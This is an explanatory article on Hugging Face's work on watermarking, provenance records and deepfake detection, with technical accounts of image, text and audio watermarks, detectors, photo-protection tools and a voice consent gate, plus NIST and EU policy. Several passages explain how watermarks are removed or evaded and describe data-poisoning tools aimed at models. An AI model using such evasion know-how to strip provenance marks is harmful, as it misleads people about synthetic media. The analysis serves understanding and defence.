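# Hugging Face's work on provenance, watermarking and deepfake detection

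## What Hugging Face published in 2024 and why

Hugging Face runs the Hub, the largest public website for sharing AI models, where anyone can upload a model and anyone else can download it. In February 2024, the company's ethics staff published a list on the Hub of tools for marking, tracing and detecting AI-generated content. About two weeks later, they published a guide, "AI Watermarking 101". Both were about deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered media that show a real person doing or saying something they did not.

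Hugging Face's staff were writing from an awkward position, because the company offered tools against deepfakes while also distributing software that can produce them. The Hub exists mainly to spread open models, whose trained parameters (the numbers a model learns and then runs on) anyone can download, run and change. Once a copy is on someone's own computer, Hugging Face can neither see nor stop what that person makes with it.

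### The company, its buyer and its ethics staff

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the Hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and over 18 million users. Many of the tools in the 2024 work are Spaces, demos that run a model in the browser. For example, a visitor can upload a photograph and get back a watermarked copy without installing anything. The list is a Collection, the Hub's name for a curated page of links to models, datasets, papers and Spaces. Hugging Face's *Open Data*, another collection by the same staff, links to a Metropolitan Museum dataset, books from the British Library and copies of Wikipedia, most of which other people uploaded. Hugging Face recommends the tools in its collections but did not necessarily write them.

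Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face, in which it already held a stake, for $12.93 billion. The deal had not closed by 4 December. Nvidia still aims to close it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026), but regulators have yet to clear it. In October, Stan (2026) relayed in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. He said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation, among other things, but did not mention deepfakes or the rules on what people may upload.

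A group called Machine Learning and Society does most of the ethics work. It grew out of BigScience, an open research project on the design of large language models that Hugging Face hosted from January 2021 to May 2022, with more than a thousand participants. In a three-year retrospective, Hugging Face (2025) counted over 60 pieces of work from the team and listed "start from the AI we see" among its principles, which in practice means choosing research questions based on what people are doing on the Hub. Yacine Jernite, whom Tech Policy Press lists as Head of Machine Learning and Society, leads the team. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, is the company's chief ethics scientist, and Giada Pistilli's Hugging Face profile gives her title as principal ethicist.

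### The deepfakes that prompted the work

Late in January 2024, pornographic deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X for most of a day. One image drew 47 million views before X removed it (Saner, 2024, *Can Anything Stop The Deepfakes?*), and Swift's fans did most of the work of reporting the posts. X eventually blocked searches for her name. The images came from the message board 4chan and from a Telegram group that distributes abusive images of women, according to reporting by 404 Media that Popsugar summarised. 404 Media also found that people often made this kind of content with Designer, Microsoft's free image generator, which is a closed commercial product and not an open model from the Hub. Microsoft then closed the loophole that allowed it.

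Around the same time, an AI-generated robocall imitating President Joe Biden discouraged people in New Hampshire from voting. New America's *Utilizing the Online Crowd* (2024) discusses the robocall alongside the Swift images. Hugging Face's *AI Watermarking 101* (2024) opens with both cases and with videos of the actor Tom Hanks. The team had in mind deepfakes used to sell products, manipulate people's images without their consent, phish for private information, and mislead voters.

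These harms work in different ways, which affects what a tool can do about them. The robocall depended on listeners believing the voice was Biden's, so a clear label would have defeated it. The Swift pictures could degrade her whether or not anyone believed they were real, and a caption reading "AI-generated" would not have made them less degrading. Mitchell described this kind of harm to Popsugar, saying that such content affects whether women are promoted and reach leadership positions, and that it "fundamentally influences how you see yourself".

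### The collection and the guide

Mitchell announced the collection, "Provenance, Watermarking and Deepfake Detection", in February. Creative Collaboration's *Hugging Face empowers users with deepfake detection tools* (2024), a repost of a Mashable article, reported the announcement on 13 February. Mitchell presented the tools as "state-of-the-art technology" for dealing with "the rise of AI-generated 'fake' human content". Google and OpenAI had both recently started watermarking the images their own generators produce, so watermarking was already the industry's preferred approach. The collection held 14 items after an update on 1 April 2024.

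Hugging Face described the collection as "technical tools for more control over non-consensual synthetic content". That aim is wider than labelling, which helps viewers know what they are looking at, because it also concerns the consent of the person in the picture, who may not care whether viewers are fooled. The clearest example is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Hugging Face's content policy forbids such material, although Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the Hub built to produce it. On its Ethics & Society page, Hugging Face recommended the same collection as "especially important" because of possible malicious use of generative AI in elections, a concern about deceived viewers. The 14 items had to serve both purposes, but few of the tools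 serve both equally well.

The guide came out on 26 February. The A.I. Ethicist, a newsletter, credits it to Sasha Luccioni, Jernite, Derek Thomas and others. They covered images, text and audio in turn, explained what makes each hard to mark, and pointed to tools on the Hub that readers could try. They argued that it takes a long time to counter disinformation, clear people wrongly accused of faking real content, or deal with images of people who never agreed to them, and that much of the damage happens before any correction arrives. Hugging Face therefore wanted ways to identify AI-generated content "quickly and systematically". Watermarking was the main method, and Hugging Face concluded that "AI watermarking is not foolproof, but can be a powerful tool".

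The argument is good for fast identification but weaker for watermarking, because a watermark speeds things up only when whoever made the content chose to mark it or used a generator that marks everything. A watermark also does little for someone whose genuine recording is called a fake, since the absence of a mark is equally consistent with a real recording and a fake from a generator that adds no marks.

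Mitchell made a more modest and more defensible case in an interview for VentureBeat's *Invisible AI watermarks won't stop bad actors*. She said watermarks may not stop people who mean harm, but they are a "really big deal" for people acting in good faith who want something like a nutrition label on AI content. She valued being able to trace where content came from and how it changed along the way. When Hugging Face began working with Truepic, a company that certifies the origin of images, Truepic quoted Jernite giving a similar reason: as synthetic images get harder to tell from the real ones used in training, people need help to manage and annotate them. On this view, the tools are for cooperative users, unlike the people who spread the Swift images.

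Mitchell and Luccioni also wrote about the subject for younger readers, in a Teen Vogue op-ed with Allendorf, Witko and Trevelin. In a 2025 post on her Hugging Face profile, Mitchell announced an easy way to add visible watermarks to the output of demos. That October, the team released what Hugging Face calls a voice consent gate, a demo in which a voice-cloning model starts only after the speaker has said a consent phrase aloud.

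### Four aims under one name

Luccioni, Jernite and Thomas used "watermarking" loosely. They wrote that a watermark may be meant to keep data out of AI training, protect content from manipulation, mark a model's output or detect AI-generated material. They treated the signing of files separately, in a passage that also covers "poisoned" images. But several of the tools they discussed leave no recoverable mark. GLTR, for example, only compares a text with what various language models would have been likely to write. This loose usage carried over into the press. Creative Collaboration listed Photoguard among tools that embed detectable watermarks, but its next sentence gave the tool's actual purpose, which is to make a photo "immune" to AI editing.

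Other surveys divide the field into more categories. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* separates watermarks, provenance records and detectors that look for telltale patterns. It also adds a method that the Hugging Face guide leaves out, in which a generator's operator stores all its output and lets people search it. That method suits a company running a closed service but not open models, because someone who runs one at home doesn't send a copy of the output to anyone. NIST, the US standards agency, also treats testing watermarks, recorded metadata and content-based detectors as separate problems.

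It helps to know what each Hub tool named in the guide or the February news report is for, and who has to act before it can work.

| Aim | Who has to act, and when | Tools on the Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Mark a model's output | Whoever runs the generator, during generation or just after | Imatag (images); Watermark for LLMs (text); WaveMark and AudioSeal (audio) |
| Sign a file | Whoever makes or edits the file, before passing it on | Truepic (images) |
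| Detect unmarked fakes | The viewer or the platform, once the content is in circulation | A general deepfake detection Space (images) |
| Protect photos from AI use | Whoever holds the photo, before posting it | Fawkes; Photoguard |

A watermark is a visible or hidden pattern placed in content so that people or software can recognise its origin. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 put a row of five coloured blocks in the corner of each picture, which anyone could see and crop out. Imatag hides its pattern in the image itself. Finding a hidden pattern requires a watermark detector, which is software that looks for one particular watermark. Imatag's detector finds only Imatag's marks, so a negative result doesn't rule out other watermarks.

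Signing adds a record of an image's provenance, meaning where it came from and how it was made or edited, to the file without changing the picture. Content Credentials are cryptographically signed records of this kind that follow an open standard called C2PA, and the signature lets other people check that the record is valid. Because the record can describe a camera as well as an AI model, signing is the only approach here that can offer positive evidence that a photograph is genuine, which makes it the most likely to help someone falsely accused of faking one. However, the record is easily lost. Social media sites often strip such data when a user uploads a file, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it, as Creative Collaboration pointed out. To address this, Truepic has combined signed records with watermarks and tested the combination on the Hub with another company, Steg.AI.

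A deepfake detector is a classifier, a model trained to sort things into categories, that estimates from the content alone whether something is synthetic. It is the only one of these tools that a viewer can use without the cooperation of whoever made the content. It can miss fakes, and it can produce false positives, flagging authentic or human-made content as AI-generated. The guide's team had tried the general detector on the Hub and found that its performance varied with the quality of the image and the model that had generated it.

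Fawkes and Photoguard are for people whose photos might be misused. Each makes a barely visible change to a photo that is meant to stop AI systems from learning from it or altering it. Fawkes is aimed at facial recognition and Photoguard at generative editing. They are supposed to prevent fakes rather than help viewers identify them afterwards, as the other tools do, so they come closest in the collection to the "control" in its description. But the change has to be made before the photo goes online, and if someone's face is already all over the internet, as Swift's was, unprotected copies will always be available.

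## How the watermarks and signed records work

A generator can mark its output while producing it, or someone can mark the finished file. Hugging Face thought marking during generation could be more robust because it is automatic, but it requires access to the model. Marking the finished file also works on the output of closed commercial models, though it may not suit text. For images, IMATAG adds the mark during generation and Truepic adds it afterwards.

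### Marks from inside the image generator

IMATAG modifies Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. The names of IMATAG's models on the Hub refer to Stable Signature, a method for latent diffusion models introduced in *The Stable Signature* (2023). Latent diffusion models compose a picture in compressed form, and Stable Signature changes only the decoder, the final component, which turns the compressed picture into pixels.

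Training has two phases. In the first, the developers train two networks together. One hides a string of bits in a picture, and the other, the extractor, learns to read the bits even after someone has altered the picture. The developers then discard the network that hides the bits. In the second phase, they choose a fixed string of bits as the signature and adjust the decoder until the extractor reads that signature in every picture the decoder produces. After that, a user types a prompt as usual and the picture comes out already marked. The second phase takes little training. *GaussMarker* (2025), which used Stable Signature as a comparison, needed only 2,000 images and 100 training steps for it.

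To check a picture, someone runs the extractor and compares the bits it outputs with the signature. If the bits from an unmarked picture behave like coin tosses, they would match a whole 32-bit signature about once in four billion pictures. At least 28 bits would match about once in 100,000. The checker can therefore accept a few wrong bits after an edit and still be fairly sure that the picture is marked.

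The mark fails when an edit garbles too many bits, and which edits do that depends on how the extractor was trained. *GaussMarker* used an extractor trained on more kinds of alteration, including blur and rotation. It withstood those alterations better, but the images were slightly worse. IMATAG seems to offer users a similar choice, since it uploaded its modified decoder in four strengths, from "weak" to "extreme".

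Hugging Face's guide described IMATAG's detector as private, which makes it harder for someone to keep editing a picture until the detector no longer finds the watermark. However, IMATAG lists a detector on its Hub page, an image classifier last updated in January 2024, which may be a simpler version of the private one. By June 2026, IMATAG's image watermarking Space was showing a runtime error, so visitors could no longer try the method in the browser.

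### Signed records

Truepic launched two Spaces in October 2023 (Truepic, 2023). In the first, "Gen AI with Content Credentials", a visitor generated a picture with one of several models on the Hub, and Truepic's software attached a signed record that the picture was AI-generated. The Space displayed this information over the picture. The record stayed with the file when the visitor moved it to any editing tool or website that supported C2PA.

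Signing uses standard cryptography. The software calculates a hash, a short string derived from the image data, and adds it to the record alongside the statements about origin. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which a certificate links to a named organisation. The hash no longer matches if someone changes the image, and the signature fails if someone changes the record. People can check signatures without being able to make them, so Truepic can keep its watermarking code closed while publishing a library that verifies Content Credentials.

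A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the record and that nobody has altered the signed material since. It doesn't prove that the record is true. If someone photographs a deepfake on a screen with a camera that signs its pictures, the record that a camera took the photograph will be correct. The viewer still has to decide whether to trust the signer. A missing record, like a missing watermark, doesn't prove anything about where a file came from.

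Truepic's second Space, "Watermarked Content Credentials", was the test with Steg.AI, meant for files that lose their record on upload. It added Steg.AI's hidden watermark and the record at the same time. Such a watermark can carry an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the record, so a viewer can recover the history of a stripped file. Truepic said the combination would help provenance information survive compression and other everyday edits, but gave no survival rates in its announcement.

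A recovered record is also weaker evidence than one still attached to its original file. Compression changes the image data, so the original hash won't match the copy, and only the watermark links the image to the record. Anyone who can copy the watermark onto a different image could attach the wrong history to that image.

### Visible labels in Gradio

Hidden marks and signed records help only people who have software to read them and think to use it. Hugging Face's *Visible Watermarking with Gradio* (September 2025) announced visible watermarks as a simpler option in Gradio, the company's library for building Spaces. To mark an image or video, a developer adds one parameter to the code that displays it and supplies a logo or label to go on top. For chatbots, the developer supplies a line of text, which Gradio adds to any response a user copies.

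Gradio could watermark videos before the announcement. In *Watermark?*, a Hub discussion from 2024 or earlier, clem suggested that a Space should mark its videos, and another participant replied that Gradio could already do it. The label can also be a QR code that links to more information. Hugging Face's *Watermarking with Gradio*, a demo for trying these marks, has controls for the label's size and opacity.

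People who share deepfakes usually share files, so it matters whether the label is part of the file or only appears on the web page. Gradio's *Image* documentation lists the watermark parameter but doesn't cover this. According to C# Corner's *Gradio Visible Watermarking for Image, Video, and Chatbots*, the label is only a display overlay for both images and videos, and the downloaded file doesn't contain it. That is probably wrong for video. In *Support additional image file extensions for gr.Video watermark (e.g. WebP, GIF, BMP)*, dataCenter430 noted that Gradio makes the video overlay with FFmpeg, a video-processing program, which suggests that it writes the label into a new file. For images, a developer can check by downloading one. If the label is missing, C# Corner's short script can draw it into the pixels before export.

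Even a label in the file is easy to remove. The image label sits ten pixels from the bottom right corner, so cropping will remove it, and anyone can delete the extra line from copied text. Hugging Face recommended visible watermarks "in order for people to know what's real and what's synthetic". That overstates what watermarks can show, because unlabelled pictures may also be synthetic.

### Red and green words

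A text watermark has to influence which words the model chooses, because plain text has no pixels in which to hide a pattern. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed doing this with red and green lists. Hugging Face describes the method in its guide and offers it in Text Generation Inference, its toolkit for running language models.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each choice, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The watermark adds these steps:

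1. The software runs the previous token through a hash function to get a number.
2. It uses the number to seed a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It favours the green tokens, picks the next one and starts again with new lists.

Anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists from the text alone. They don't need the model.

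In the hard version, the model never uses a red token. This is easy to detect but produces bad text. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but the model can't write it when it is on the red list. The soft version adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token. With δ = 2, the odds of any green token against any red one rise by a factor of about 7.4. If a green token and a red token were equally likely and were the only candidates, the model would pick the green one 88% of the time. But if "Obama" was red and had a 98% probability before the change, the model would still write it about 95% of the time, assuming a quarter of the remaining probability was on green tokens. The soft version therefore has the most effect where several tokens would do equally well.

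The detector counts the green tokens and asks whether there are more than chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number that are green, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. Someone writing without knowledge of the lists would use about γT green tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so z is the number of standard deviations G is above the count expected by chance.

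Suppose γ = 0.25 and a text of 100 tokens has 50 green ones. Chance would give about 25, with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so z ≈ 5.8. A text of 16 tokens with 8 green ones has the same green share, but its z is only about 2.3. This is much weaker evidence, since roughly 3% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least 8 green tokens by luck. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a text as watermarked when z is above 4, which limits false positives to about 3 in 100,000. If half its tokens are green, a text needs about 48 tokens to reach a z of 4.

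The guide mistakenly describes the last step as calculating the probability that the text came from the model. The test gives the probability that an unmarked text would have this many green tokens, and the two probabilities can be very different. If a site checks a million unmarked texts and 30 marked ones, it should expect about 30 false alarms, so around half of its alarms will be wrong even though the test is working as designed.

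Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the soft version on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and detected 98.4% of them at the threshold of 4. The misses were mostly passages where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reproducing memorised human text. Repetition can cause false positives. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written article that keeps repeating the name gains a green token each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues propose counting each repeated phrase only once.

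Light editing doesn't remove the watermark from a long text. In a passage of 1,000 tokens that are all green, with γ = 0.5, changing 200 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each token also determines the list for the next one. That leaves z at about 6.3. The soft version is easier to remove, since only about 80% of tokens were green in the experiment. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who knew the lists could bring a 1,000-token text of that kind below the threshold by changing about 120 well-chosen tokens. An editor who didn't know them would have to change around 400. Correcting a few sentences changes far fewer tokens than that, but a full paraphrase could easily change more.

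### How SynthID Text differs

Hugging Face later added SynthID Text, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to Transformers, its library for running AI models. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), Google put the watermark into the Gemini app and website before releasing the method openly.

SynthID Text replaces the two lists with a tournament, which *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes. The software draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and the same token can appear more than once. A tournament with m rounds needs 2 to the power of m candidates, so three rounds need eight. A secret key and the recent text determine a score for each token in each round. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and the winner of the final round becomes the next token. To detect the mark, someone with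 the key recalculates the scores of the text's tokens and checks whether they are unusually high. As with red and green lists, this doesn't require the model.

The tournament doesn't favour any word on average. Suppose the model gives "coffee" and "tea" equal probability, and there is one round with scores of 0 or 1. Half the time, the draw produces one of each. If "coffee" has the higher score, it wins all of those matches and is chosen 75% of the time overall. If "tea" has the higher score, "coffee" is chosen 25% of the time, and if they tie, 50%. Averaged over all the possible scores, "coffee" is chosen 50% of the time, which matches the model's original probability. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that this holds for any number of rounds with two competitors per match. Red and green lists with a fixed δ have no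 such guarantee. SynthID Text also has a setting with more than two competitors per match, which makes the watermark stronger but removes the guarantee.

The guarantee holds on average over many keys and contexts. With one key and one context, "coffee" has the same advantage every time, which an outsider can look for. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* applied a test designed for red and green lists to Gemma-7B, an open Google model, with SynthID Text switched on. Over 100 runs, the median p-value was 0.000, so the test clearly detected the watermark without the key.

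Predictable text is still hard to watermark, because if every candidate is "Obama" the tournament has nothing to choose between. Detecting the watermark can also be harder than the basic scoring suggests. The original release included a detector trained on sample texts, but *TextSeal* (2026) found that it "degrades sharply" on unfamiliar kinds of text and needed retraining for each new use. *TextSeal* used a z-score instead.

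### Marks in sound

According to the guide, audio watermarks usually sit at frequencies people can't hear, below about 20 Hz or above about 20,000 Hz. This can't be true of AudioSeal, the main audio tool the guide recommends. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, trained it on audio sampled 16,000 times per second. A digital recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, here 8,000 Hz, so it can't contain a mark above human hearing. Such a high mark would be a poor choice anyway, because ordinary phone calls and many compressed formats discard those frequencies. Filtering out low rumble would similarly remove a mark below 20 Hz.

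WaveFuzz and VenoMave, which the guide also lists as approaches to audio watermarking, are data poisoning methods. WaveFuzz alters voice recordings so that systems trained on them perform badly. VenoMave plants altered recordings in a speech recogniser's training data so that it transcribes a chosen phrase incorrectly. Neither adds a mark for identifying a recording later, so they are more like Fawkes than AudioSeal.

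AudioSeal hides its watermark underneath the speech. People have trouble hearing a quiet sound when a louder one is playing at the same time and at the same frequencies, so San Roman and colleagues penalised the system in training wherever the watermark was loud compared with the speech around it.

The researchers trained two networks together, a generator and a detector. The generator takes a recording and produces a faint second waveform of the same length, which is added to the original to make the marked recording. The detector estimates the probability that the mark is present at each sample. During training, the researchers repeatedly replaced tenth-of-a-second stretches of marked audio with the original sound, silence or another recording, so that the detector would learn exactly where the mark started and stopped. They also applied edits such as filtering, added noise, echo, changes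 of speed and MP3 compression, and used an edit more often when the detector did badly on it.

AudioSeal can locate a marked passage inside a longer recording to within 1/16,000 of a second. This would help if someone inserted a cloned sentence into a real interview, provided the cloning software had marked it. The mark can also carry a 16-bit message identifying which model made the speech. In tests, researchers could almost always pick the right model out of 1,000, even after the audio was edited.

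San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal mainly with WavMark, an earlier tool that hides 32 bits in each second of sound. Ten of those bits are a fixed pattern that marks where a message begins. WavMark's detector searches for this pattern in steps of a twentieth of a second, and the search is slowest when the audio has no watermark, as with most audio online. AudioSeal's detector goes through the recording once and is up to 100 times faster.

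Listeners rated the sound quality of recordings watermarked with AudioSeal at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 72 for WavMark and 80 for the untouched recordings. The margins of error were six or seven points, so AudioSeal may not sound better than WavMark. But its watermark had roughly 17 times as much power relative to the speech as WavMark's, which suggests that hiding it under the voice worked.

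The researchers reported near-perfect detection across a wide range of edits, and *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) repeats the claim that AudioSeal survives "real life audio manipulations". Much of that robustness comes from including the edits in training, so the results are less informative about new compression methods or combinations of edits that training didn't include.

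Even a small error rate matters at scale. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion recordings a day. If its detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would have to review about a million genuine recordings every day.

AudioSeal adds a watermark to existing speech and cannot generate speech itself. Meta included it in its SeamlessExpressive and SeamlessStreaming translation demos, where all the output is synthetic, so the mark reliably indicates AI-generated speech. But AudioSeal can mark any recording, including one of a real voice. A positive result shows that someone ran the audio through AudioSeal, and telling whether the voice is synthetic requires knowing who did that and why.

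## Detectors, protective tools and the limits of open code

A watermark or signed record helps only if someone has added one, and people who make deepfakes to deceive or humiliate have little reason to. Hugging Face therefore also pointed readers to software for detecting fakes among unmarked content, and to software meant to stop people from making them.

### Judging unmarked images

Developers build a deepfake detector by training a classifier on images labelled as real or fake. The classifier gives each new image a score, and the operator chooses the score above which an image counts as fake. The classifier learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, such as a faint seam around a swapped face or a regular pattern in the fine detail, usually without developers specifying what to look for. A few video detectors look for signs of life instead. FakeCatcher, for example,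 estimates blood flow from tiny changes in skin colour, which is difficult with heavy makeup, poor lighting or a low frame rate.

A picture generated from scratch has no seam around the face, so a detector that relies on seams will miss it. Fine patterns differ between generators, and resizing, compression or a screenshot can erase them. These limits explain why the guide's team found the results "variable".

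*A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) lists AUC scores for 14 detectors from DeepfakeBench, a benchmark that trains every detector on the same set of face videos. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Xception, a widely used detector, averaged 0.95 on data like its training set but 0.77 on other datasets. Face X-ray, which looks for seams, fell from 0.94 to 0.70. None of the 14 scored above 0.79 on unfamiliar data.

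These detectors date from 2018 to 2022 and were designed for altered faces, so the scores don't measure how well a current detector handles images from a current generator. But Erokhin and Komendantova found similar drops across surveys and benchmarks whenever the generator was new or someone had processed the image afterwards. European regulators don't yet rely on such detectors. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the EU's guide for companies that must mark AI output, that such detectors were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the legal standard.

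Even a good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of real images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Real | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged images, about a third, are fake. If half of the 1,000 images were fake, the same detector would flag 500, and 90% of those would be fake. A newsroom checking a few suspicious pictures can therefore learn much more from a flag than a platform scanning everything its users upload.

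The detector in this example also performs better than most would on unfamiliar images. If the scores for real and fake images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.77 that flags 10% of real images will catch only about 40% of fakes. It would flag about 115 of the 1,000 images, about 20 of them fake.

### Judging text

GLTR, the text tool in the guide, runs a passage through a language model and shows how likely each word was, according to the model. Language models mostly produce likely words, so a long passage with few unlikely ones looks machine-written. But people also write predictable prose, especially in formal documents, and GLTR leaves the final judgement to the reader.

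OpenAI withdrew its text detector in 2023 because it wasn't accurate enough. Teachers had been using it to check whether students had written their assignments with ChatGPT. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of human writing, a teacher with 30 honest students should expect it to flag three of them.

Hugging Face wrote in the guide that it was "currently impossible" to detect whether a language model had generated a text without access to that model. This claim was too strong in 2024 and still is. Watermarked text can be detected without the model, because the test for red and green words needs only the rule that produces the lists. For unmarked text, developers can train a detector on samples of a closed model's output, or compare a passage with the predictions of a different, open model. Both methods can do better than guessing, because models trained on similar text tend to assign high probability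 to the same words.

Detectors cannot prove that AI wrote a text, because a person could have written the same words. Short or edited passages are especially difficult to classify. Even for watermarked text, Bontcheva and colleagues accept that companies may restrict detection to vetted users, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results may be misleading.

### Protecting photos

Four tools in the guide make small changes to pictures to interfere with AI systems, but they don't all protect against the same thing:

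- Glaze is for artists. It is meant to stop a model from learning to imitate their style.
- Nightshade is meant to damage models trained on pictures without permission. A model that learns from enough altered pictures of dogs may draw something else when a user asks for a dog.
- Fawkes is meant to stop facial recognition systems from learning to identify someone from their photos.
- PhotoGuard is meant to stop people from editing a photo with generative AI. It changes the pixels so that the editing model misreads the picture and produces an unconvincing result.

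Hugging Face made strong claims for all four tools. It wrote that AI algorithms "can't create new images" from pictures altered with tools such as Glaze and PhotoGuard, and that tools such as Nightshade and Fawkes make it "impossible for AI systems to learn what people look like". In the same sentence, it said only that this makes it "harder" to generate fake images of people, which is more reasonable. But four months later, Hugging Face told NIST that these tools poison images to disrupt training, "preventing the generation of fake images".

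One problem is that Fawkes and Nightshade have other targets. Even if Fawkes worked perfectly against facial recognition, an image generator could still learn to draw the person's face. The changes these tools make to images are also designed around particular models, so they may not affect others. Once a protected photo is online, its owner can't update the copies people have already saved, but anyone who wants to misuse them can wait for a better model. Researchers who later tested similar tools found that ordinary image processing or a different model could often defeat the protection.

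These tools may still be worth using, since they cost little and a casual user of one editing app may give up when it produces a bad result. But PhotoGuard's alterations are not enough reason for someone who fears a determined harasser to post a photo.

### Asking for consent before cloning a voice

With voices, Hugging Face tried putting the protection in the generator. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) describes a demo of the voice consent gate, which works in three steps:

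1. A language model writes a short text for the speaker to read. It includes a sentence that gives consent and names the cloning model, and usually a second sentence about an everyday subject such as the weather, which adds a wider range of speech sounds.
2. The speaker reads the text aloud, and speech recognition software transcribes the recording.
3. If the transcript matches the text, the cloning model starts, using the same recording as its sample of the voice.

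The text is new each time, so an old recording of someone agreeing to something else won't match. Hugging Face also recommends accepting audio only from a live microphone, so that people can't upload an edited file.

Using one recording for both consent and cloning is the cleverest part of the design. Speech recognition checks the words but not the speaker, so anyone can pass by reading the sentence, but an impostor who does so gets a clone of their own voice. To clone someone else, they would need a recording of that person saying the new sentence. They could fake one with another cloning tool, though someone with such a tool would have little need for the demo. Hugging Face acknowledged that the recording could be faked and called the design "not foolproof".

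This protection disappears in one variation Hugging Face suggested, where the model learns the voice from separately uploaded recordings. Someone could then give consent in their own voice and upload recordings of another person. Preventing that would require checking that the two voices match, which Hugging Face listed as a possible improvement. The basic demo also lets the user type any text after the gate opens, without the speaker approving what their cloned voice will say.

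Hugging Face invited people to copy and change the code, and one commenter soon reported adding support for more languages. Someone else can just as easily delete the gate, or avoid it by downloading an open cloning model and running it directly. The gate therefore works only on websites whose operators keep it switched on. It is most useful to a company that wants to offer voice cloning responsibly and needs a record that each speaker agreed.

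### What openness gives away

The same problem affects watermarks. In the guide, Hugging Face argued that openness helps developers build on each other's ideas and improve their systems, but also described three ways it helps people avoid watermarks. If the generator's code is open, it is "trivial to remove the watermarking step". If only the watermarking method is open, people can study it to learn which edits will break the mark. And if anyone can use the detector, people can keep editing a fake until the detector no longer recognises it.

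Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outside researchers can't easily test a private watermark and the public has to rely on the company's claims. A private detector is also of little use to someone who wants to check a suspicious image.

IMATAG keeps its detector private, which makes it harder to test whether an edit removes the watermark. But the code that calls its watermarker is open, so anyone running that code can leave out the call. Truepic opened only the software for checking signed records. This is a better choice because it doesn't help anyone forge a signature, though people can still delete the record.

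Developers can also build the mark into the model's parameters, as Stable Signature does with its modified decoder, which leaves no separate step to delete. This works well against people who download a model and run it unchanged, who are probably the majority. But someone who has the parameters can train the marked decoder further or replace it with an ordinary one.

Further training can weaken or remove a watermark even when nobody intends it to. People routinely adapt open models to new subjects and styles, and this training usually does nothing to preserve a watermark. Researchers have removed Stable Signature's mark through further training with little visible damage to the pictures. Researchers have also trained language models to produce watermarked text without any extra code, but the watermark tends to fade when someone trains the model on ordinary text. A built-in mark is still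 a useful default, but developers can't count on it to survive in modified copies.

### What Hugging Face told NIST

Hugging Face sent NIST three submissions in 2024, in February, June and September. The June submission, by Avijit Ghosh, Jernite and Irene Solaiman, was about NIST's draft guidance on the risks of generative AI. In it, Hugging Face wrote that watermarking "can be unreliable and not yet tamperproof", which is blunter than anything in the guide. Hugging Face also recommended combining technical tools with governance and public education, and asked for clear labels on AI-generated content from media outlets.

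Hugging Face argued that filters added late in development had proved insufficient against abusive content, and that developers should start by choosing training data carefully. It also said that systems "built solely for the purpose of creating nonconsensual content should be banned". The word "solely" means the ban would not cover general image models, which people can also use to create such content.

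### What EU law now requires

NIST's guidance is voluntary, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes marking a legal duty for providers, which develop AI systems, or have them developed, and offer them under their own name, even for free. They must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text so that software can detect them, as far as is technically feasible. Deployers, which use AI systems in their work, must tell people when they publish a deepfake.

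| Who | Duty under Article 50 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a system launched on or after 2 August 2026 | Mark output and make it detectable | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system already on the market by then | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Deployer who makes a deepfake | Disclose that it is artificial | 2 August 2026 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the later date was a grace period. A provider that doesn't mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

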